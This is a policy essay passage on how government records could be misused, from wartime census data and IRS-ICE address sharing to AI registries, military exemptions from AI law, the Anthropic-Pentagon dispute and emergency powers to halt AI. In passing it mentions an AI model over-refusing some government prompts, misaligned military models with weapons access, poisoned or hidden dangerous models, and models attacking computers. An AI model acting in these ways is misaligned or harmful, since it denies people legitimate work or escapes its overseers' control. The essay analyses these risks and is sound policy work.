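Before the Second World War, US law barred the Census Bureau from releasing information that identified individuals. From late 1939 the FBI and military intelligence agencies pressed for access to it. The bureau's director, William Lane Austin, resisted but had to retire after the 1940 election. His successor, J. C. Capt, supported giving them access, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Super Punch's *Secret use of census info helped send Japanese Americans to internment camps* (2019).

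Two days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Census Bureau published the first of several reports on people of Japanese ancestry. It then gave the army maps showing how many of them lived on each city block, and sent a senior statistician to San Francisco to help with their removal. The government interned about 120,000 people. The maps showed the army which blocks to search, although Kenneth Prewitt, a later director of the bureau, says in LAist's *Yes, the Census Bureau helped make the Japanese American internment possible* that the information "revealed no one's individual identity".

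In March 1942 the Second War Powers Act suspended census confidentiality, after the Census Bureau had helped lobby for the change, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007). The bureau long denied releasing names, and as of 2001 Seltzer and Anderson had found no conclusive evidence that it had. They later found that in August 1943 it gave the Secret Service names of Japanese Americans in Washington, DC, during an investigation into a reported threat to the president. Scientific American's *Confirmed* reports that they also found five later requests from law enforcement or surveillance agencies, none of them about Japanese Americans. They told Fordham University that the 1943 release was legal because the wartime act permitted it. Congress restored confidentiality in 1947.

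The names came from Washington more than a year after the West Coast removals began, so they are not evidence that the army used census names to find people on the West Coast. The block maps helped, but the army might have carried out the removal without them.

In the twentieth-century cases Seltzer and Anderson studied, officials seemed to cooperate more out of career opportunism and professional zeal than out of ideology, patriotism or fear. Lentz and Capt were both well-regarded experts, although the harms they contributed to were very different. Officials who are proud of a registry may look for new uses for it themselves.

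### Tax records and immigration enforcement

People in the United States give their addresses to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) so that it can collect tax. In April 2025 the IRS agreed to share information with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). ICE then asked for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people, and that summer the IRS disclosed 47,289, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026).

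The tax code allows some disclosures for non-tax criminal investigations. The request must include the taxpayer's name and address, and the information may go only to officials "personally and directly engaged" in the case. In this instance, one ICE employee received all the addresses.

A federal judge found that the IRS broke the law about 42,695 times by giving ICE confidential taxpayer information without first establishing that ICE's requests contained the taxpayers' addresses (Fortune, *The IRS turned over confidential taxpayer info to ICE ‘approximately 42,695 times’*, 2026). In these cases, the IRS matched a name and tax number without checking the address that ICE had supplied. Its system accepted any five- or nine-digit number as a postcode, and some entries read "Unknown Address". The IRS says fewer than 5 per cent of all the disclosures involved an incomplete or insufficient address.

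In February 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington found that the written agreement for the IRS to share taxpayer data with ICE was probably lawful. But on 8 September, in another case, the same court upheld an order against the way the IRS had carried it out. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* quotes the court calling the procedure a "dramatic change in agency policy".

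A judge in Massachusetts has also barred ICE from using the addresses it already holds. She found that ICE was not "organizationally capable" of keeping criminal investigations separate from civil enforcement, according to Shaw's *Gov urges 1st Circuit to lift block on IRS-ICE data sharing*. Groups supporting the plaintiffs fear that the government would also use the addresses to collect civil immigration fines, which would go beyond the criminal investigations that justified the transfer.

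The government replies that, under the tax code, the IRS "shall disclose" an address after a valid request. It adds that the agreement covers only people under final removal orders, and that noncitizens must already give the Department of Homeland Security their address. At an October hearing, appeals judges suggested that the government's reading could expose nearly anyone's tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

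A new administration interpreted an old exception more broadly and applied it to over a million people at once, without Congress changing the law. ICE had already received the addresses when the first court order came in November 2025. Courts can forbid ICE from using them, but it is hard to check whether anyone already has.

### Danish records that the occupiers did not get

Denmark had no official register of Jews, but the Jewish community kept its own records. On 31 August 1943, thieves took papers from the law office of the community's chairman. Tammes recounts that the community moved its remaining records to a regional archive and the national archive on 8 September. German soldiers raided the community's offices nine days later and found little. The German plan to arrest Denmark's roughly 8,000 Jews then leaked, and resistance groups took about 7,200 people to Sweden by boat.

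The records stayed out of German hands because their keepers noticed the danger and had a safer place to put them. The leaked warning and the nearness of neutral Sweden probably saved more people than withholding the records did. Destroying a registry gains time, but a government that controls the country can often compile another. In Athens, Italian forces destroyed their lists of Jews when they withdrew, and a rabbi refused to supply a new one. The Germans then ordered Jews to register at the synagogue and deported many of them in March 1944.

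### Who would appear in AI records

The wartime cases can help show how a government could turn AI records to other purposes, but they are a poor guide to how much harm the records would do. Most proposed records would list companies and machines, and none needs to include religion or ethnicity.

| Record | Whom it would expose | Possible misuse of accurate, secure data |
|---|---|---|
| Chip ownership register | Firms and foreign buyers | Seizing chips, or putting pressure on owners who oppose the government |
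| Customer identification by cloud providers | Start-ups, researchers, dissidents and foreign customers | Finding critics who rent computing power and cutting them off |
| Training-run reports | AI developers and their research staff | Passing a company's plans to a favoured competitor |
| Incident files | Companies, employees who report problems, and users whose requests a filter blocked | Punishing honest reports, or treating blocked users as suspects |
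| Logs of user activity | Anyone who uses a model, especially dissidents and foreign users | Finding people by their opinions, health or plans |

Keeping a register accurate and secure does not protect against these misuses, and an accurate register is more useful to an abusive government than one full of errors.

Chip registers carry the least risk for ordinary people, because few individuals own data-centre chips, but the registers could still harm companies. Anderson and Seltzer trace how the United States came to promise businesses that their statistical returns would be confidential, and how two statutes in 1942 changed that practice. A government at war would obviously want a list of every large stock of AI chips, and it could use the records from location checks to find them.

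The customer identification proposals that Ansari reviews would have cloud providers record each customer's identity, ultimate owners, key personnel and stated purpose. A human rights group that rented chips to search satellite images for prison camps would have to put that purpose on file. Foreign customers would be especially exposed, because they have little influence over the government that could demand the file.

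The June order against foreign access to Anthropic's models gave companies a reason to collect more data about their users. A developer that wanted to keep serving American customers under a similar order would need to record every user's nationality, and another agency could later ask for those records.

Reporting rules for training runs could cover more companies without any change in the law. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari notes that the computing power used for frontier models has doubled roughly every six months. If smaller developers also start using more computing power, a fixed threshold will cover many that legislators did not have in mind.

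Incident files let regulators learn from one company's mistake before another repeats it. But because filters like Anthropic's also block harmless requests, even an accurate file of blocked users would include security researchers who had done nothing wrong. Misuse would also make the files less complete, because a developer that expected its incident reports to count against it in a licensing dispute would have a reason to report less. The organisations suing over the IRS addresses say that sharing them has a similar effect, discouraging immigrants from filing tax returns.

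User logs are the most dangerous of these records because they can contain people's private thoughts in their own words. They may help investigators trace a cyberattack or learn how a model behaved before an accident. That is a reason to preserve particular conversations after an incident, but it only weakly supports giving a regulator every user's conversations.

### Safeguards and later governments

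Purpose limits are laws that restrict what an authority may do with data. Seltzer and Anderson find that such laws appear to work well in normal times, but that governments repeal or ignore them in a crisis. The United States suspended census confidentiality in both world wars.

The tax case gives some reason for optimism. The law specified who could receive an address and what a request had to contain, so judges could compare those conditions with what officials had done. A law that limited a chip registry to "safety purposes" would give a court much less to enforce. Detailed limits can restrain a new administration if courts are independent and outsiders can sue. They do not protect against a government that also controls the legislature, because it can change the limits.

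Short retention periods are a more durable safeguard. A new government can stop future deletions, but it cannot recover records that its predecessor properly destroyed. But investigators sometimes need old records, such as the visitors' books that Vodafone Greece destroyed, and a misaligned model might cause harm long after its training. A regulator could keep training reports for years and routine user logs for only a few days, and a court could order it to preserve evidence after an incident.

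Aggregation means publishing or sharing totals instead of individual entries. The census block maps show that totals can still expose a group when they cover small areas. AI totals could expose companies because there are few large developers. If only two operate in a country, each can subtract its own computing power from the national figure and learn the other's. Aggregation also offers no protection against a later government if the regulator keeps the original entries.

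Separate custody divides records among several holders, but this achieves little if they all obey the same government and that government changes. Seltzer and Anderson count the decentralised Dutch register of recent decades as an example of separate custody, but the wartime registers were also local. By early May 1941, all but twelve of the country's 1,050 municipalities had responded to the order to register Jews.

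A government has less power over a records custodian in another country. For one sensitive survey, researchers stored names and answers separately and kept the file linking them abroad, beyond the reach of domestic courts. A chip registry could do the same, although the foreign custodian might have its own reasons to misuse the file. Cryptography can also limit what each holder can disclose.

The safest course is to leave sensitive details out from the start. After the Second World War, the Dutch authorities removed religion from both the census and the population register. Seltzer and Anderson call this the ultimate safeguard but point out that nobody can always predict which details will become dangerous. Some regimes, for example, have persecuted people for living in cities or having an advanced education.

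AI regulators could still collect much less information than some proposals suggest. In one scheme that Ansari describes, cloud providers would count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approached a regulatory threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. If providers asked customers to state their purpose only above that threshold, most small-scale researchers and campaign groups would never have to do so.

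## Security agencies exempt from the rules they impose

Most AI laws exempt armies and intelligence services, so limits on what a regulator may collect do not usually bind them. Yet they use some of the most capable models, and the National Security Agency advised on the June suspension of Anthropic's models.

### Exemptions in law

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers private contractors as well as armies. Lawmakers probably added that phrase in response to a 2020 ruling by the EU's highest court that EU law still applies when a government orders phone companies to keep customer data for national security.

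The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion. A model on public sale stays under the Act even if a defence ministry buys it, and a military system comes under the Act if the police start using it. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose. The Act restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, but an intelligence service could run the same software on the same cameras for national security.

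The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a 2024 human rights treaty, has a wider exemption. Article 3 excludes national defence. States also need not apply the treaty to activities "related to the protection of" their national security interests. Those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions, but the treaty's own oversight duties do not apply to them.

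The US executive branch largely writes the AI rules for its own security agencies. The Biden administration's framework of October 2024 banned some uses outright, such as removing humans from decisions about nuclear weapons, but agencies' own AI officers could waive many other safeguards. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". In June a presidential memo required suppliers to get government approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026).

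The bills before Congress would do little to change this. The AI Kill Switch Act applies to large companies, so an intelligence agency that ran its own model would not have to maintain a switch. A company that supplies the Pentagon might be covered but unable to comply. Anthropic, for example, cannot reach or shut down its models once they are running on the Pentagon's systems, and the June memo would require it to ask permission first. The Secretary of Homeland Security could therefore stop the public's copy of a dangerous model while the military's copy kept running.

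The three licensing proposals also regulate developers, and none appears to cover a model that an agency builds for itself. The SAFE AI Act would come closest to covering military models, because evaluators would test a model before its developer used it internally, and a military version may be built from that model. Under the MONITOR Act, coverage of military models would depend largely on whether delivering one to a classified network counts as a release.

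### Governments' reasons

Secrecy is the most obvious reason for these exemptions. A test report on a military model could show an enemy what the model can do and where it fails. That is a good argument against publishing the report, but not against letting inspectors with security clearance read it.

European drafters also had limited legal powers. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Council of Europe's founding statute puts national defence outside its remit. This explains why neither body set AI rules for these areas, but national parliaments could still have written their own.

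Governments also argue that they have to match their adversaries, because a military that spends months on tests may fall behind one that doesn't. This argument is strong for defence against cyberattacks, where a short delay could do serious damage, but much weaker for surveillance of a country's own citizens.

Security agencies have their own overseers. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development, and a special court supervises some surveillance. Inspectors general investigate abuses from inside each department. These overseers understand classified work better than a civilian AI regulator would, but some lack independence. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's.

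### What the exemptions leave uncovered

The exempt uses include some of the most dangerous, such as offensive hacking and selecting targets. A misaligned military model may already have access to a weapons network, which a misaligned model in a civilian company would have to break into.

Critics also fear that companies could escape civilian rules by working for the state. Under the AI Act, a developer cannot exempt a public model just by finding a military customer, but it could put its riskiest work into a version made only for the state. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon has begun to deploy frontier models tuned for military use. A civilian regulator would struggle to check whether such a version was for military use only, because the contract and test results would probably be secret.

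Exempting the government from a halt would also leave it alone at the frontier of AI. Something close to this happened briefly in June, when selected federal agencies and companies regained access to Mythos 5 before everyone else. In a longer halt, the exempt agencies could continue the work the halt was meant to stop, with fewer outside researchers able to spot a problem. Rival states would have little reason to keep to a pause that did not bind American military laboratories. A leader with exclusive access to advanced AI might also use it to seize power.

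### Anthropic's two limits

In 2026 the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing to drop two limits on military use of its Claude AI models. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The agreement already allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

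The limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude existed only in the contract, so Anthropic relied on the Pentagon to follow them. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the terms, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For instance, US agencies can lawfully buy location data on Americans from commercial brokers. Analysts could never read all of it, but an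 AI system could combine it into a profile of almost everyone. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that the company was both a danger to national security and essential.

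Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and told all military contractors to end any commercial activity with the company. Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

The formal designation followed on 3 March. It was based on a four-page risk assessment by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

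### Each side's case

The Pentagon argued that a commander must be able to rely on a tool during an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, although Amodei later confirmed the company had no objection. Government lawyers pointed to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude had refused some prompts. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

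The government changed its account of the danger during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it had no access to deployed models, the government argued instead that the company might secretly "poison" a future version. Anthropic could do that, as could any other AI supplier.

Anthropic argued that it had stated its terms openly, which was the opposite of sabotage. It said the government was punishing it for its public statements on AI safety and had acted without giving it a chance to respond.

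The company's limits were narrower than the dispute suggested. It did not ask to approve individual missions, and it had accepted many uses that other critics of military AI oppose. But the Pentagon had a reasonable complaint about the exceptions. If the account of the December meeting is accurate, an officer facing an unforeseen attack might have had to call the company.

### Conflicting rulings

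Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the government's actions later that month and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and that officials had skipped required steps, including a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that no statute supported the order to contractors. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

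The federal appeals court in Washington heard the challenge under the other statute. In April it refused to suspend the designation during "an active military conflict", weighing that against the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could make military operations fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not a danger the statute covered, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply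 chain risk* (2026).

| | San Francisco case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose conduct counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Was the designation lawful? | No | Yes, by 2–1 |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| Latest status | Ruling still in effect after the Washington decision | Request for a rehearing pending in late November |

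The difference in wording explains part of the disagreement, because it is easier to call a stubborn contractor "any person" than an adversary. It does not explain why the courts disagreed about retaliation. Lin had strong evidence of retaliation. Hegseth announced the punishment before Michael wrote the risk assessment, and in it Michael complained about Anthropic's conduct in the press. The NSA also reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

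On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words showed which threats the law was meant to address. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive.

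### A private limit on an elected government

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. His argument has democratic force because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and another company might set limits that most voters would hate. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that a supplier of critical military technology should not keep control over lawful uses of it.

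A supplier has a veto only if the government cannot buy elsewhere. According to the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work off Anthropic by September. Anthropic's refusal caused the military some delay and trouble but did not stop it from doing anything another supplier would permit, so the refusal gave Americans little lasting protection from surveillance.

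The promise to keep to "lawful" uses is also weaker than it sounds when officials interpret the law in secret. Leaked documents revealed in 2013 that the NSA was collecting records of millions of Americans' phone calls. A secret court had approved the programme, but in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the statute had never authorised it. It would be better for Congress to limit surveillance through a public statute, but until it does, a company's refusal at least makes the issue public.

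The designation may harm oversight more than the loss of the contract does. Seventeen former officials warned that the Washington ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). The Pentagon had counted an executive's question about an operation as evidence against Anthropic, so engineers at other suppliers who notice a military model behaving strangely now have a reason to keep quiet.

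### Oversight of classified AI

At the May hearing, Katsas worried that Claude was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both remarks apply to every frontier model the Pentagon might buy instead, and both are good reasons for someone outside the chain of command to examine all of these models.

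Inspectors with security clearance could check how security agencies use AI without exposing secrets. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, sends inspectors into the intelligence agencies and publishes an annual report that can leave out sensitive details. An AI inspectorate would also need engineers who could run their own tests and read the logs of how agencies use a model. Its head would need protection from dismissal by the officials it inspects.

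Legislative committees can demand answers and cut budgets, but these powers restrain agencies only when committees use them. One of the statutes in the Anthropic case required Hegseth to tell congressional committees which milder measures he had considered. He sent six identical letters that did not discuss any, and Lin noted that Congress had not asked for more. Committees may press harder from January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Secrecy will still restrict them, as it did when senators who knew about the phone records programme could give the public only vague warnings.

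Domestic overseers cannot reassure a foreign rival, so an international pause would need reciprocal inspections of military sites. One precedent is New START, a nuclear arms treaty that let the United States and Russia each inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. They did not have to trust each other, because each could check the other's declarations, and a country that refused inspections could lose its own access. But inspections stopped in 2020 and had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026. AI would also be harder to inspect than missiles. Inspectors at a military data centre could count the chips and measure the power supply without reading any files, but they could not easily tell whether the chips were training a forbidden model or running a permitted one.

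## Emergency powers and a standing authority to pause AI

A government that wanted to halt dangerous AI today would have to improvise, as the Commerce Department did with export law in June. Some researchers want governments to prepare instead, by building the means to enforce a halt and passing a law on who may order one. Such a law would grant an emergency power, and governments have long misused such powers.

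### The case for preparing early

Barnett and colleagues list what authorities might need to restrict the training of new models, the running of existing ones, and post-training, which adapts a model after its main training. They also rate how ready each measure is. Authorities could already track chip shipments, inspect data centres, spy on foreign projects and follow the movements of leading researchers. But in 2025 there were no working prototypes of chips that securely enforce limits on their own use, or of AI auditors that could find forbidden work without exposing private data. Many of the measures that are ready are therefore intrusive, and a government that imposed a halt next month would have to rely heavily on watching people.

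One plan, called Last-minute Wake-up, assumes that leaders act only after AI has done substantial harm. Authorities would first deal with the immediate danger, then set up a lasting system of control that monitors computing power worldwide and bans some kinds of research.

Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to halt AI development if they wait. Better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 in three years, and inspectors would find it much harder to spot. A halt also becomes more expensive as businesses come to depend on AI. Since nobody knows how to recognise the point of no return, Barnett recommends acting early. Governments would track chips, steer small buyers towards renting computing power through the cloud,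 and make developers report their models' capabilities.

The campaign group ControlAI wants governments to have kill switches and to practise using them. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* suggests shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months.

The argument for acting early is strongest for things that take years to build, such as chip records and a trained inspectorate. A legislature can grant legal authority much faster, but laws passed in a crisis tend to be broad. Congress authorised military force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and presidents were still relying on that authorisation two decades later. This is a good reason to write a law for halting AI while there is time to argue about it. But if nobody can tell when the danger becomes acute, it will also be hard to tell when the government no longer needs the power.

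### The parts of an emergency power

At least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*. Emergency laws differ in six main ways:

- **Trigger:** what has to happen before anyone can use the power.
- **Declarer:** who decides that it has happened.
- **Scope:** what the government may then do.
- **Duration:** how long the power lasts.
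- **Renewal:** who can extend it, and by what vote.
- **Review:** who can examine the decision and overturn it.

### Germany, 1919–33

Article 48 of the Weimar constitution let the German president take any necessary measures if public order was seriously disturbed or endangered. He could suspend seven basic rights with no time limit, but parliament could cancel his measures by a simple majority. President Friedrich Ebert used the article often in the early 1920s, against uprisings and during hyperinflation, and the republic survived.

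In July 1930 parliament rejected the government's budget measures, and Ebert's successor, Paul von Hindenburg, enacted them by decree. Parliament voted to cancel the decree. Hindenburg then dissolved parliament and issued a new version. In the election that followed, the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107. By 1932 the president was issuing about 60 emergency decrees a year, while parliament passed only five laws. After the Reichstag fire in February 1933, Hindenburg signed a decree suspending civil liberties that stayed in force until 1945.

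Review of emergency powers under Article 48 of the Weimar constitution failed because the president could dissolve the parliament that was supposed to check him. The article was also too vague about what counted as an emergency, which let him treat a budget dispute as a threat to public order. The Depression and a divided parliament contributed heavily to the republic's collapse, so a better Article 48 might not have prevented it.

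### India, 1975–77

In June 1975 an Indian court convicted Prime Minister Indira Gandhi of election offences and annulled her election to parliament. Thirteen days later, without first consulting her cabinet, she had the president declare an emergency because of "internal disturbance". Her government censored the press and detained more than 100,000 people without trial.

Parliament had to approve the emergency within two months, and did so while many opposition leaders were in jail. The constitution set no time limit after that. Parliament then barred courts from reviewing the declaration, and in 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that detainees could not challenge their detention. The emergency ended in March 1977, after Gandhi called an election and lost.

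The first safeguards to fail were the limits on what justified an emergency and who could declare one. "Internal disturbance" could mean almost anything, and the person who asked for the emergency had the most to gain from it. A 1978 amendment to India's constitution replaced the phrase with "armed rebellion" and required a written cabinet decision. Both houses must now approve an emergency by a two-thirds vote within a month, and again every six months.

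India has not declared a national emergency since. But strict rules on declaring emergencies can push a government towards using other powers. The Israel Democracy Institute says the many presidential orders issued under Narendra Modi amount to "an undeclared rule by executive decree".

### The United States since 1976

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 was meant to end permanent emergencies. Declarations lapse after a year, as The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains, unless the president renews them with a notice. Congress could originally end an emergency by a simple majority in each chamber. A 1983 Supreme Court ruling made that unconstitutional, so Congress now needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In 2019 it voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution.

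Presidents have declared 91 emergencies under the National Emergencies Act, and more than half are still in effect, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). One of them, over Iran, dates from the Carter administration. POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act* finds that Congress has effectively ended only one. Renewal has failed as a check because the president, who holds the emergency powers, also decides whether to keep them.

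The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets a president block or regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. US export controls depended on IEEPA from 2001 to 2018 because Congress had let the ordinary statute lapse.

In 2025 Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to put tariffs on imports from almost every country, and changed them at will. One tariff on Chinese goods went from 34 to 125 per cent in about a week. On 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the act does not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts contrasted IEEPA with a trade law that limits emergency tariffs to 15 per cent and 150 days.

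The ruling narrowed the scope of the power but did not change the renewal rules, and the court did not decide whether there had been a real emergency. The ruling came about a year after the first tariffs. Lower courts had ruled against the government but paused their own decisions, so the tariffs stayed in force throughout, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). An AI company that was ordered to halt and won its case a year later would probably have lost its place in the market by then.

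### Do emergencies damage democracy?

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020), a study of 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016, found that a democracy was 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), put the figure at 59 per cent. These are relative increases. If a democracy had a 2 per cent chance of eroding in a normal year, a 75 per cent increase would raise that chance to 3.5 per cent.

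Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019) measures democracy using a database of assessments by more than 3,000 experts, which showed 54 cases of serious erosion or breakdown. Its analysis adjusts for economic development and inequality. When a serious decline coincided with an emergency, democracy collapsed in 86 per cent of cases. But about 77 per cent of all democratic declines since 1900 have ended in breakdown, so the 86 per cent figure is weak evidence about the effect of emergencies in particular.

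The link may not be causal, because a coup attempt or a terrorist campaign can lead to an emergency and also damage democracy in other ways. Leaders who already want more power may also be more likely to declare an emergency. After the failed coup of 2016, Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, used emergency decrees to jail more than 40,000 people and dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs. He might have done much of this without emergency powers. Lührmann and Rooney themselves compare emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorism harms democracy mainly by strengthening the state's security apparatus and corroding politics, and less through emergency powers.

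Governments also sometimes break their own emergency rules. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali examined 853 declarations and classed 115, about 13 per cent, as unlawful. Unlawful declarations were more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters. An AI emergency might resemble turmoil in this respect, because people would disagree about whether it was happening.

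Broad powers may not even help with the emergency itself. In natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, more people died, for a given number affected, where the constitution gave the government greater emergency powers. The power to suspend basic rights accounted for much of the pattern. However, whether the government had declared an emergency made no significant difference. If the powers themselves caused deaths, they should have mattered most when governments could use them. Sweeping emergency clauses may instead be more common in countries that handle disasters badly. The finding is also weak evidence about AI, because switching off a dangerous model may remove the danger, whereas censoring newspapers does nothing to stop a flood.

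### Emergencies that ended on time

Some governments do give emergency powers back. President Nixon's import surcharge of 1971, which he called temporary, lasted less than five months. In February 2022 Canada's government invoked the Emergencies Act against protesters who had blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings, and had banks freeze some of their accounts. It revoked the emergency after nine days. The act limits a declaration to 30 days unless Parliament extends it, and requires an inquiry afterwards. A short emergency can still be improper, but outsiders were able to examine this one. The inquiry found the declaration justified, but in 2024 a federal judge ruled it unlawful.

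Governments can also keep emergency powers, or make them easier to regain, when an emergency officially ends. France ended its emergency in 2017, two years after the Paris attacks, but only after parliament had written several of the powers into ordinary law. V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding* recounts that in March 2020 Hungary's parliament passed a law letting the prime minister, Viktor Orbán, rule by decree indefinitely. Parliament repealed that law in June, but made it easier for the government to declare a health emergency in future.

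### How an AI pause differs

Unlike a flood, an AI emergency might be visible only in a classified test or a company's internal logs. Officials could then halt a model without showing the public the evidence, as they did in June. Britain has a partial remedy for secret evidence in some national security cases. Security-cleared lawyers called special advocates see the evidence and challenge it on behalf of the person affected, although they usually cannot discuss it with that person afterwards. An AI court could use security-cleared engineers in the same way.

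It would be even harder to establish that the danger had ended, because a hidden copy of a dangerous model can sit on a disk for years. If the law let a halt continue until AI was safe, the halt could last forever. An emergency law should therefore allow a halt only for a specific incident, such as a model attacking other computers, and the halt should end when engineers have contained that incident or when a fixed period runs out. A pause that may last decades is a policy, so a legislature should have to pass it as an ordinary law.

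An AI halt might also fall on only three or four very rich companies, whereas Gandhi's emergency fell on huge numbers of people, most of whom had little power. The companies can afford the best lawyers, and their customers would complain loudly. But with so few targets, a government could easily punish one for political reasons, and a company that depends on government contracts may prefer to negotiate, as Anthropic did. Wealthy companies could also lobby to end a halt that ought to continue.

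### Safeguards and their costs

Sunset clauses end a power on a set date, but they do little if the holder can renew it alone. The *Article One Act* (Office of Rep. Chip Roy, 2026) would require an act of Congress to renew a national emergency. The Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies* proposes a two-year limit on any emergency a president declares. Requiring congressional approval might change less than supporters hope. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2019), when senators proposed a similar requirement in 2019, the Congressional Budget Office expected Congress to approve most declarations, though emergencies might be fewer or shorter.

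Escalating supermajorities make each renewal of emergency powers harder than the last. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed them after the 2001 attacks. Under his plan (Ackerman 2004), a simple majority could sustain an emergency for about two months, and further two-month extensions would need 60, then 70, then 80 per cent. A party with a narrow majority could sustain an AI halt for the first two months but would then need its opponents' votes, which makes it hard for one party to use a halt against its enemies. The rising threshold also helps companies, because at the 80 per cent stage they would need to win over only 21 of 100 senators to restart a dangerous model.

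South Africa's constitution has a milder version, which requires 60 per cent of the lower house to approve the second and any later extension. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government avoided this requirement by using a disaster law that let a minister renew restrictions every month for two years. A US administration could similarly avoid a strict AI law by sending another export-control letter, unless Congress prohibited that.

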